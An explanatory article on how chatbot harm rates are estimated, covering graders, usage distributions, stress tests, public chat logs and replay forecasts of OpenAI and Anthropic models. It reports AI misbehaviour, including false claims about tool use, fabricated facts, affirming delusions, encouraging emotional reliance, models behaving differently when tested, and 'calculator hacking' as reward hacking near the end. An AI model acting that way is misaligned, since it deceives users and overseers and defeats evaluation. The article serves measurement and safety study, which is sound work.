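# Simulated user populations and the estimation of chatbot harm rates

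## What must be known before a chatbot's harm rate can be stated?

A chatbot is a computer program that replies to people's messages in ordinary language. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which developers train first to predict how text continues, using enormous amounts of writing, and then to act as assistants. These systems sometimes write things their developers have forbidden, mislead users about what they have done, or agree with the delusions of someone who is ill. How often this happens in public use depends on how the model responds to each kind of message, and on who uses it and what they send. Developers can test the responses before release, but they need a stand-in for the public to supply the messages, and a poor one can make the estimated rate very inaccurate.

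OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of models released in July 2026, gives a typical published figure. OpenAI estimated that its automatic labelling would mark about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with GPT-5.6 Sol as breaches of its harassment policy. To interpret this figure, readers need to know what counts as a breach, what does the labelling, why the rate is per turn when the risk is to people, and which turns the estimate covers.

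### Misbehaviour and harm

Misbehaviour is in what the chatbot writes, while harm happens to a person, and either can occur without the other. If a user coaxes a chatbot into writing a forbidden scene of gore for a horror story and then closes the window, the chatbot has misbehaved but the user is unharmed. Conversely, a diet plan that breaks no rule and suits most readers could injure one with an eating disorder. Most published rates count misbehaviour because developers have the chatbot's text but no access to the person who read it.

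Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in a thousand. The patterns they identified included replies that endorsed a user's belief in being persecuted, and complete scripts for delicate personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. The researchers could identify this potential from a transcript, but a transcript does not show what later happened to the user.

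Alleged injuries also come to light through lawsuits. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* mentions that a court has coordinated mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. Lawsuits concern actual people, but counting them gives only the numerator of a harm rate, and nobody knows what share of injuries reaches a court.

Calculating a harm rate from a misbehaviour rate also requires knowing the chance that a given reply injures the person who reads it. That chance varies from reader to reader, and *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises most safety evaluations for testing a model's replies without regard to who is asking or why. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to test person and model together, by measuring which malicious tasks people can accomplish with the model's help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes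 that understanding a system's risk in practice requires examining real deployments, including how different users interact with the system and what happens as a result. Such studies are slow and expensive, and in the meantime "harm rate" is mostly used loosely to mean a misbehaviour rate.

### What a grader does

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so developers use a second language model, called a grader. The grader is given a written definition of some misbehaviour and labels each response as containing it or not. The rate is the share of responses labelled as containing the misbehaviour.

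Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used graders of this kind at OpenAI for 20 categories, from sexual content to deceiving the user about tool use. They froze each grader's instructions before release and applied them unchanged to real traffic afterwards, so that the forecast and the outcome were measured in the same way. They state that their rates are rates of labels, produced by procedures they had validated but which "may be imperfect".

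Graders can label acceptable responses as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that, on a set of difficult prompts about hate, the share of responses graded acceptable fell from 94.3% for the previous model to 86.8%. OpenAI found that the lower score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. There is also not always a settled answer for a grader to match. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judging replies to people in mental distress agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. And when a misbehaviour is rare enough, even a very accurate grader can raise more false alarms than true ones.

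The outputs that are graded may also differ from what the public sees. OpenAI's figures for disallowed content measure the model without the product's filters, and OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 users to encounter lower rates than those it published.

### Turns, conversations and people

A chatbot's deployment rate is how often it misbehaves over all its real traffic. The rate can be per turn (one user message with the chatbot's reply), per conversation, or per user over some period. Williams and colleagues had their graders label only the last reply in each sampled conversation, which gives a rate per turn. The figure from Sharma and colleagues is per conversation.

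The choice of unit can change a rate several-fold. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.01% of messages do, a sevenfold difference. Both figures describe what users write, not what the chatbot replies.

No general rule converts a rate per turn into a rate per user. Suppose 30 of every 100,000 replies are bad, and each user sends 100 messages a month. If every bad reply goes to a different person, 3% of users get one that month. If the bad replies are concentrated so that the people affected get nothing else, the share is 0.03%. The rate per turn is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone worried about vulnerable users, because in the second case a few people receive only bad replies.

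Errors can also be counted in units smaller than a turn, such as single factual claims, and the choice of unit can change the result. OpenAI reported that, on conversations users had flagged for errors, single factual claims by GPT-5.5 were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. But its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each response.

### The rate formula

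Once the misbehaviour, the grader and the unit are fixed, the deployment rate follows from two sets of numbers. Divide all traffic into kinds of request. Let *w* be the share of traffic that each kind makes up, and *f* its conditional failure rate, meaning how often the chatbot misbehaves given a request of that kind. Then

$$\text{deployment rate} = w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_n f_n$$

The shares add up to one and together form the usage distribution. They must be in the same unit as the failure rates, so shares of turns go with failures per turn. The kinds can be kinds of request, user or whole conversation. The evaluator decides how finely to divide them, but the division matters wherever failure rates differ. For example, Sharma and colleagues found substantially higher rates in personal domains such as relationships and lifestyle than overall.

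Take an invented chatbot that receives three kinds of request.

| Kind of request | Share of traffic | Conditional failure rate | Failures per 100,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 97% | 0.01% | 9.7 |
| Sensitive | 2.9% | 0.5% | 14.5 |
| High-risk | 0.1% | 10% | 10.0 |
| All traffic | 100% | | 34.2 |

The deployment rate is about 34 failures per 100,000 turns. Everyday requests almost never go wrong, but they are so common that they produce about as many failures as high-risk requests, which go wrong a thousand times as often. The requests in the middle row produce the most failures.

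Suppose an evaluator who knows nothing about the traffic writes 1,000 test prompts of each kind. The expected number of failures is 0.1 among the everyday prompts, 5 among the sensitive and 100 among the high-risk, or about 105 in 3,000. That is a failure rate of 3.5%, roughly a hundred times the deployment rate. The chatbot is the same and the grader has made no mistakes, so the whole discrepancy comes from the evaluator giving each kind of prompt a weight of one third instead of its actual share of the traffic.

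### Why a stress test gives no rate

A stress test is an evaluation on inputs chosen because they are likely to cause failure. The evaluator's set of 3,000 prompts is close to a stress test, since a third of them are high-risk. Using so many high-risk prompts helps because a random sample of 10,000 turns from the invented chatbot's traffic would contain only about ten high-risk requests and perhaps one failure among them, too few to learn from. The 1,000 high-risk test prompts produce a hundred failures. Stress tests may be the only way to observe severe and very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest failure rate that the company's method of sampling ordinary conversations can measure at about one in 200,000 messages.

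The gap between real stress tests and real traffic is about as large as in the invented case. On OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are drawn from difficult production conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time. OpenAI forecast a rate of 0.07% of turns in ordinary traffic, a ratio of about 74. For harassment by GPT-5.5, the figures were 17.8% and 0.056%, a ratio of more than 300. OpenAI has since revised the pipeline behind the GPT-5.5 forecast, so the two ratios are only loosely comparable, but they give no reason to expect a fixed conversion factor, and OpenAI does not offer one. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats that error rates on these prompts "are not representative of average production traffic".

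In the invented example, anyone who has the test results for each kind of request and knows each kind's share of traffic can reweight the results and recover the rate of 34 per 100,000. Actual stress tests are harder to correct, because the prompts are also selected within each kind of request. OpenAI built its challenging prompts around cases in which its existing models did badly, so 5.2% is the failure rate on hard sexual requests, and reweighting the categories can't turn it into the failure rate on sexual requests in general. Williams and colleagues also point out that models sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

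A stress test can compare two models on the same inputs. Suppose a new version of the invented chatbot fails on 5% of high-risk requests, down from 10%, and nothing else changes. The test score drops from 3.5% to 1.8%, and the deployment rate from 34 to 29 per 100,000. The test result correctly favors the new version but greatly exaggerates the gain. Now suppose the new version also fails on 0.03% of everyday requests, up from 0.01%. The test score is still 1.8%, to one decimal place, but the deployment rate rises to 49 per 100,000. The new version still looks twice as good on the test, even though it gives the public more bad replies than the old one. The comparison therefore holds for the inputs in the test, but it applies to traffic only if the model's behavior on other inputs hasn't changed in important ways.

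With GPT-5.6 Sol, results on challenging sexual prompts may have improved while the harm rate in ordinary traffic got worse. Its share of acceptable responses on those prompts was 94.8%, against 94.4% for its predecessor, but OpenAI forecast that the rate of disallowed sexual content in ordinary traffic would grow by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. The difference on the challenging prompts is small enough to be noise. Williams and colleagues made a broader comparison, using categories of disallowed content whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Scores on challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while forecasts from ordinary past conversations predicted it 92% of the time.

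The same team also tried to convert stress-test scores into rates. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales relating earlier models' scores to the rates those models later showed in production, then used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4. Forecasts from ordinary conversations were more accurate in six of nine categories, and the converted scores did at least as well in the other three. The conversion therefore has some value, but it requires rates from several past deployments, and those rates already reflect the usage distribution.

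### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before there were chatbots to test. In *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, an article for *IEEE Software*, John Musa (1993) of AT&T's Bell Laboratories defined the operational profile as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In practice, it is a list of everything the system does, with a probability for each item.

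Musa's standard example, in *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on the website StickyMinds, is a call-forwarding telephone service. Handling faxes, one of the service's operations, received 17% of the testing effort, or 85 of 500 test cases. Testers who run the cases in these proportions can estimate the failure rate customers will meet more or less directly from the results. Musa counted failures per "natural unit", such as a telephone call or a transaction, and the rate per turn derives from this measure.

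*Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002) distinguishes faults from failures. A fault is a defect in the program, and a failure occurs when a user finds that the program does not deliver the expected service. A fault causes no failures if nobody's use triggers it. Reliability is therefore a property of a program in a specified environment, and the same program can be reliable for one group of customers and unreliable for another.

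Poore and Trammell (1999), in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems*, wrote that a description of use must include "the infrequent and exceptional as well as the common and typical". They modelled use as a chain of states with a probability for each step from one to the next, which is closer to a conversation than a flat list is. Where information was lacking, they recommended equal probabilities as the mathematically neutral choice. That advice is risky for chatbots, because assuming equal thirds put the result of the invented test off by a factor of a hundred.

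Musa thought that finding the probabilities for a profile was seldom a serious difficulty, since a company could usually take them from a previous release, a similar product or its own business plan. He also held that even an inaccurate profile was far better than none. But RIT's *Software Reliability Engineering*, a set of university course slides, calls profiles "often 'best guesses'", particularly for new products. The probabilities are harder to estimate for a chatbot than for a telephone service, whose operations an engineer can list. A chatbot accepts any text, its replies influence what the user writes next, and two requests in the same category may have very different chances of going wrong.

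Evaluators therefore seldom try to write out the full list. Instead, they use one of three kinds of user model, meaning anything that stands in for the usage distribution. The first is replay, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation. The developer takes recent conversations from its own logs, cuts each one off after a user message, and has the new model write the next response. The second is public chat logs, which researchers outside the company can use in much the same way. One example is WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users consented to their release. The third is simulated users, which are language models instructed or trained to write the user's side of a conversation. Unlike a log, they can react to what the chatbot has just written.

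Simulated users, however lifelike, can show a chatbot's real harm rate only if the mix of simulated users matches the mix of real ones. OpenAI has simulated users hold long conversations with its models about self-harm and emotional reliance, but it deliberately makes them adversarial, so the resulting percentages are stress-test scores rather than estimates of how often harm occurs in deployment.

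## What do records of real use show about who asks what?

The most direct evidence about a chatbot's users is the text they have sent. Analysts turn a company's logs into a user model by drawing a random sample of conversations, removing names and other identifying details, having a language model sort the conversations by topic or risk, and calculating each category's share of the sample. Those shares are the weights *w* in the rate formula.

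### From conversations to shares

OpenAI publishes monthly shares for ChatGPT under the name Signals, and its *Download data and methodology* describes how it produces them. Software removes personal details from each message and detaches it from the user's account. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, then assigns the message a label from a fixed list, using up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation as context, so no researcher reads what anyone wrote. OpenAI checked the labels against human judgements on conversations from WildChat. It also uses differential privacy, adding random noise to the published counts to make it very hard to infer anything about a single message from the totals.

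Each month's sample of 100,000 messages is large enough to measure how much of ChatGPT's traffic is about cooking. But a kind of message that makes up 0.01% of traffic would appear about ten times, and that count would typically vary by about a third through chance alone. In its guide to the data, OpenAI gives a similar warning about narrow breakdowns, such as topics within one American state.

The shares also depend on how analysts draw the sample. For its first large study, OpenAI picked conversations at random and then one message from each. For Signals, it picks messages directly, which gives long conversations more weight. OpenAI says only that the shares vary somewhat as a result. The effect could be larger for mental-health risks, because the conversations in which Sharma and colleagues found Claude endorsing beliefs about persecution lasted 30 or 50 exchanges or more.

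A fixed list of labels covers only the categories its makers thought to include. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic uses to discover categories from the conversations themselves. A language model writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups the descriptions whose numbers are close. A language model then names and summarises each group. The researchers ran the system on a million conversations from Claude's Free and Pro plans and found requests ranging from hairstyle advice to help with Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Anthropic also uses the system to detect coordinated abuse.

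To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain few conversations or few users. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from Clio's output, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A language model then grades each remaining summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy. Discarding small groups can cause harm estimates to miss rare but dangerous kinds of request. Researchers can avoid this by having a model label every conversation for a risk they have defined in advance, as Sharma and colleagues did, and using the groups only to see what the labelled conversations look like.

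### What people ask for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, is the largest published study of ChatGPT's users. It analysed 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of use, writing for 28.1% and seeking information for 21.3%. By July 2025 more than 70% of use was unrelated to work, up from 53% earlier in the study. Adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the messages in an analysis that excluded minors (Harvard Gazette, 2025).

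Relationships and personal reflection made up only 1.9% of messages, according to Forklightning, a newsletter by one of the study's authors. The newsletter contrasts this figure with a *Harvard Business Review* article that named therapy and companionship as the leading use of generative AI. That article drew on posts from forums such as Reddit and Quora, where people write about uses they find remarkable and seldom mention routine ones, such as asking for a recipe. An evaluator who weighted a simulated population by forum posts would include far too many people seeking therapy.

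OpenAI now updates the shares regularly. The October release of its *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 from the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans.

Topic shares are poor weights for estimating harm, however, because a single topic can contain both trivial and dangerous requests. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with the same title based on conversations donated by users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, points out that OpenAI's "Seeking Information" category includes both symptom questions and celebrity trivia. OpenAI's finer labels have the same problem. Its instructions to the labelling model put a question about doing one's eyebrows in the same category as a request for help losing weight, which a person with an eating disorder might well send.

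Topic shares from one company's chatbot may also be badly wrong for another's. Computer programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in the 2025 study, while Sharma and colleagues classed about 40% of Claude conversations from December 2025 as software development. The units and definitions differ, but that is unlikely to explain a nearly tenfold gap.

### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of its users show signs of three kinds of trouble. It gave each estimate as a share of weekly active users and as a share of messages.

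| Sign in what the user writes | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users' share ÷ messages' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. If both used the same definition, the ratio would be higher than 3.

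The share of users is larger because one message in a week is enough to count a person, while all of that person's ordinary messages go into the total for messages. The two shares together show how concentrated the signs are:

$$\text{flagged messages per flagged user} = \text{average messages per user} \times \frac{\text{share of messages}}{\text{share of users}}$$

OpenAI's summary of the 2025 study puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, and the Harvard Gazette reports 2.6 billion messages a day, or about 26 messages per user per week. If that rate still held in October, people flagged for psychosis or mania averaged about four flagged messages each in the week, and people flagged for emotional attachment about five. These figures are rough. OpenAI rounded the share of messages flagged for psychosis or mania to 0.01%, so the unrounded estimate could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%,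 which would mean two to six messages per person instead of four.

Evaluators who build a user model need to use the column that matches what they simulate. A simulation of 10,000 people over a week should include about seven people with signs of psychosis or mania, while a sample of 10,000 single messages should include about one message with such signs. Including seven would make these messages about seven times too common.

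Platformer calculated that, among more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages amount to about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, so adding the three figures would count some people twice.

OpenAI calls the estimates initial and says they may change materially as its methods improve. It accepted some false alarms to catch more real cases. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would produce a figure of 0.01% even if no user had psychosis or mania. The estimates could also be too low, because people in a crisis do not always write anything that reveals it.

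### How often the reply is bad

The percentages in the table are weights, and calculating a deployment rate also requires the failure rate within each category. For these messages, OpenAI published only the change in the failure rate. It estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its guidelines by 65% in challenging mental-health conversations from real traffic, compared with the August 2025 version. A 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and ten times as many people would receive a bad reply in the first case as in the second.

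The same announcement reports that the updated model met the guidelines in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations. Because this was a stress test, multiplying the remaining 8% by 0.01% would not give the rate at which ChatGPT fails users with psychosis.

The study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to a deployment rate, since a language model read both sides of each conversation. It covers 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A fast model first filtered out irrelevant ones, mostly technical work, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on seven measures. Three cover the potential for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgements or lead them to act against their values. The other four cover conditions that might make this more likely. The rates below come from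 Anthropic's summary and are shares of all conversations.

| Measure | What the rating mainly describes | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude's replies | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | What the user hands over to Claude | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | What the user hands over to Claude | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
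| Vulnerability | The user's situation | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 330 |
| Attachment to Claude | The user's feelings | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Dependence on Claude | The user's habits | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Treating Claude as an authority | The user's attitude | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

Only the first row clearly measures misbehaviour, since a conversation counts as severe there if Claude confirms a delusion or makes information up. In the next two rows, a conversation counts as severe largely because the user leaves moral judgements or many decisions to Claude, so a better model might not lower those rates much unless users changed as well. The vulnerability row measures only how common vulnerability is. Dividing 1 in 1,300 by 1 in 330 would not give the chance that Claude misleads a vulnerable person, because many of those it misled may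 not have been vulnerable. When the researchers compared the groups directly, they found that disempowerment potential generally became more common as vulnerability increased.

Harm rates depend heavily on which severity level is counted. Potential for distorted actions is 53 times as common at the moderate level as at the severe one. Grading errors also matter more at the top of the scale. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can turn a moderate case into a severe one. If Claude wrongly rated 5% of the moderate cases of distorted beliefs as severe, the severe count would grow by about a quarter. The initial filter lowers the counts, because it kept only about 90% of the conversations that had a moderate or severe rating on any measure.

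The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written for them to send. They found that users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. The second figure is probably well below the true rate, because people who regret sending a message have little reason to tell the chatbot.

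Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software. To predict the overall rate for a different mix of users, an evaluator might weight these rates by topic share, but the published shares would need further work first. They add up to well over 100%, presumably because a conversation can have several topics. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to differ substantially between companies, both because the models behave differently and because they attract different people.

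### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers outside the companies cannot sample these logs and mostly rely on two public collections. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to let them collect the conversations anonymously. People reached the service through Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) reports that the collection contains 1,039,785 conversations from 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024, fewer than half of them in English. The models were mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. A later edition, WildChat-4.8M, extends to July 2025.

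LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset from 2023, also contains about a million conversations. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the conversations came from a demonstration of the Vicuna model and from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare the answers of different models. The dataset covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses. Many visitors to such a site probably come to test the models, so their questions may differ from those they ask in daily life.

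Neither collection is a random sample of chatbot users. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat-4.8M with 2024 conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The gap between the two is wide even among light users, those active on ten days or fewer.

| Subject | Bing Copilot, light users | WildChat, light users |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 3.5% | 21.6% |
| Programming | 5.1% | 14.5% |
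| Entertainment | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.6% |

WildChat's users most resembled the heaviest users of Bing Copilot. Hicke and Tomlinson suggest that the Hugging Face site attracted such users, which is plausible because few people go there for help with everyday tasks. Bing Copilot is an imperfect standard for comparison, because Microsoft tied it to a search engine and nearly half or more of its traffic was simple fact lookups. But programming made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT's own use, which also suggests that WildChat contains too many programmers.

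Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of prompts with identical wording in the later WildChat traffic, apparently from programs using the free access to translate text or pick out names. They dropped everything from September 2024 onwards to avoid most of these prompts. The earlier data can also contain odd concentrations of requests. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring the two collections, found a cluster of requests for prompts to feed the image generator Midjourney in WildChat, and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

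WildChat is also a poor source for rates per user. It identifies people only by a scrambled form of their internet address, which changes when someone switches networks and may be shared by several people. After removing the most suspicious addresses, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 each. A person who discusses the same delusion every evening for a month could easily be counted as several people.

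Zhao and colleagues found a richer variety of potentially toxic requests in WildChat than in the other collections they examined. That helps researchers who are looking for failures, but the frequency of such requests in WildChat is weak evidence of their frequency in ordinary traffic. Cleaning the data can change the mix further. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* excluded conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit before drawing its sample of 100,000. That suited a study of failures that users do not notice, but it means nobody can use the sample to estimate how often a chatbot gives in to people who try to make it misbehave. Researchers have directly tested how well WildChat predicts failure rates despite these biases.

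### People and uses missing from the logs

A company's own logs have gaps too. For the Signals data up to December 2025, OpenAI excluded people who had opted out of letting it train on their messages. It also removed deleted conversations and everything from deactivated or banned accounts. These exclusions may hardly matter for a study of everyday use, but they probably remove a disproportionate share of risky conversations. People who deliberately misuse a chatbot are more likely to get banned, and someone who has written about abuse or suicide has more reason to delete the conversation than someone who wanted a recipe.

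Temporary chats, which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history, may hide similar material. There are no good figures on how many people take such precautions. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), a small study of students, found that three participants had used temporary chats, two had deleted their histories and two had opted out of training.

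Business traffic is mostly absent from these records. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reports that OpenAI does not train on data from its business and education plans by default. Signals omits enterprise use and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and the figures for Claude cover only consumer conversations. United Nations University notes that the 2025 study also left out people who used ChatGPT without logging in.

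OpenAI can exclude only those minors who give their real age. A fifteen-year-old who claims to be twenty is counted as an adult. The logs therefore contain some minors, but the age field does not show how many or which conversations are theirs, so an evaluator does not know what share of a simulated population should be minors.

Logs also go out of date. Between April and September 2024, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of Bing Copilot's tasks, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the approximately 12,000 people they followed over those months hardly changed their habits. Most of the shift came from new users whose habits differed from those of earlier users, so following existing users more closely would not have revealed it.

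Harmful patterns may also change over time. Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs up or down, and found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose even within the topics where it was already most common, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. The researchers could not determine the cause, and the people who leave ratings may have changed.

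A forecast made by replaying a company's logs through a new model has all these gaps. It also leaves out requests that people will make only once the new model can handle them. Logs can become outdated even if the new model has no new abilities. An evaluator who used Bing Copilot's logs from early April 2024 to test a model for late September would have given text generation about half the weight it needed.

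## Can replaying past conversations forecast a new model's failure rate?

A company with recent logs can estimate a deployment rate without working out the share of each kind of request. It can draw past messages at random, have a new model answer them, and measure the share of replies that a grader labels as bad. That share estimates the deployment rate directly because every kind of request turns up in the sample about as often as in real traffic. OpenAI published such estimates when it released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Williams and colleagues have since tested how well the method predicts what happens after a release.

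### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers first draw user messages from recent conversations, giving every eligible message the same chance. Suppose someone asked GPT-5.2 for a packing list, then for the total weight of the luggage, and then for cheap flights, and the researchers draw the second message. They keep the prefix, which consists of the first request, GPT-5.2's packing list and the question about weight, and delete the rest. The unreleased model then answers the question about weight in an environment as close to the real product as they can make it.

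Next, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has named yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of categories before they freeze the graders and calculate the forecasts.

If the company releases the model, the researchers grade real conversations with it in the same way. They then check whether their categories missed an important new misbehaviour, whether each known misbehaviour became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates came to the real ones. A stress test score can't be checked this way because it isn't a rate in real traffic.

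### The conversations and the categories

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Like OpenAI's Signals data, the sample omits enterprise accounts, Codex and people who have opted out of training. It also omits Temporary Chats, OpenAI's own staff, API use and any conversation with an attached file. The real rates measured after release have the same exclusions, so an accurate forecast for this traffic is not evidence that the method would work for the excluded traffic.

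Of the 20 categories, 11 cover content that OpenAI's policies disallow, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and replies that mirror or escalate a user's delusional beliefs. The other nine cover what the researchers call misaligned behaviour, mostly forms of dishonesty. For example, a model might invent search results, falsely claim to be working in the background, or describe first-hand experiences it cannot have had. To label these, the grader reads the model's written reasoning as well as its reply. A reply counts as fabricating facts, for instance, if it presents something as true that the reasoning indicates is false.

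Many of these behaviours are so rare that even large samples contain few cases. The forecast for extremist content from GPT-5.4 was 1.3 per 100,000 replies, which is two or three in a sample of 200,000.

### How close the forecasts came

Replay forecasts did well at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. For disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, Williams and colleagues found that replay was 92% accurate (12 of 13 cases), compared with 54% (7 of 13) for Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's stress test. Replay's one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where the simulated rate fell from 56 to 38 per 100,000 and the real rate rose from 53 to 89.

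The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stress test. Three of its six misses were in extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test predicted no change. Without those three cases, replay was right in nine of ten and the stress test in seven. Failing to detect a change is a real weakness, but when the stress test did detect one, it usually got the direction right. If small changes are included, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the stress test in 16.

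Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor error (the larger of the predicted and observed rates divided by the smaller) for the forecast and for the assumption that GPT-5.2's rate would stay the same.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Error of forecast | Error if rate unchanged |
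|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2× | 1.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
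| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The top row shows replay's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the forecast was almost exactly right. A forecast that assumed no change would have missed the increase.

Over all 20 categories, however, replay was no better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same. The median factor error for GPT-5.4 works out at about 1.5× for both methods. Replay came closer in 11 categories and GPT-5.2's rates in nine. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates across three releases. But GPT-5.4's rates range from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000, so any forecast that separates the common misbehaviours from the rare ones will correlate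 strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates.

The researchers point out that replay did better in categories whose rates changed more, where a forecast matters more. It beat the old rates in eight of the 11 categories that moved by at least 1.5×, and in three of the nine that moved less. But they could sort the categories this way only after the release, once the real changes were known. The sorting also nearly determines the result, because assuming no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less than that in the second. The better argument for replay is that it sometimes gives advance warning of a change, which the old rates never can.

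The errors for GPT-5.4 also tended to make the model look safer than it was. Of the 11 disallowed-content forecasts, eight were too low, two were too high and one was right. Forecasts were too low in the two categories most relevant to concerns about vulnerable users. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance three times as often as forecast, and it mirrored or escalated delusional beliefs 5.2 times per 100,000 replies, against a forecast of 3.1.

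### Calculator hacking and other surprises

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser tool only to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, where it was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study.

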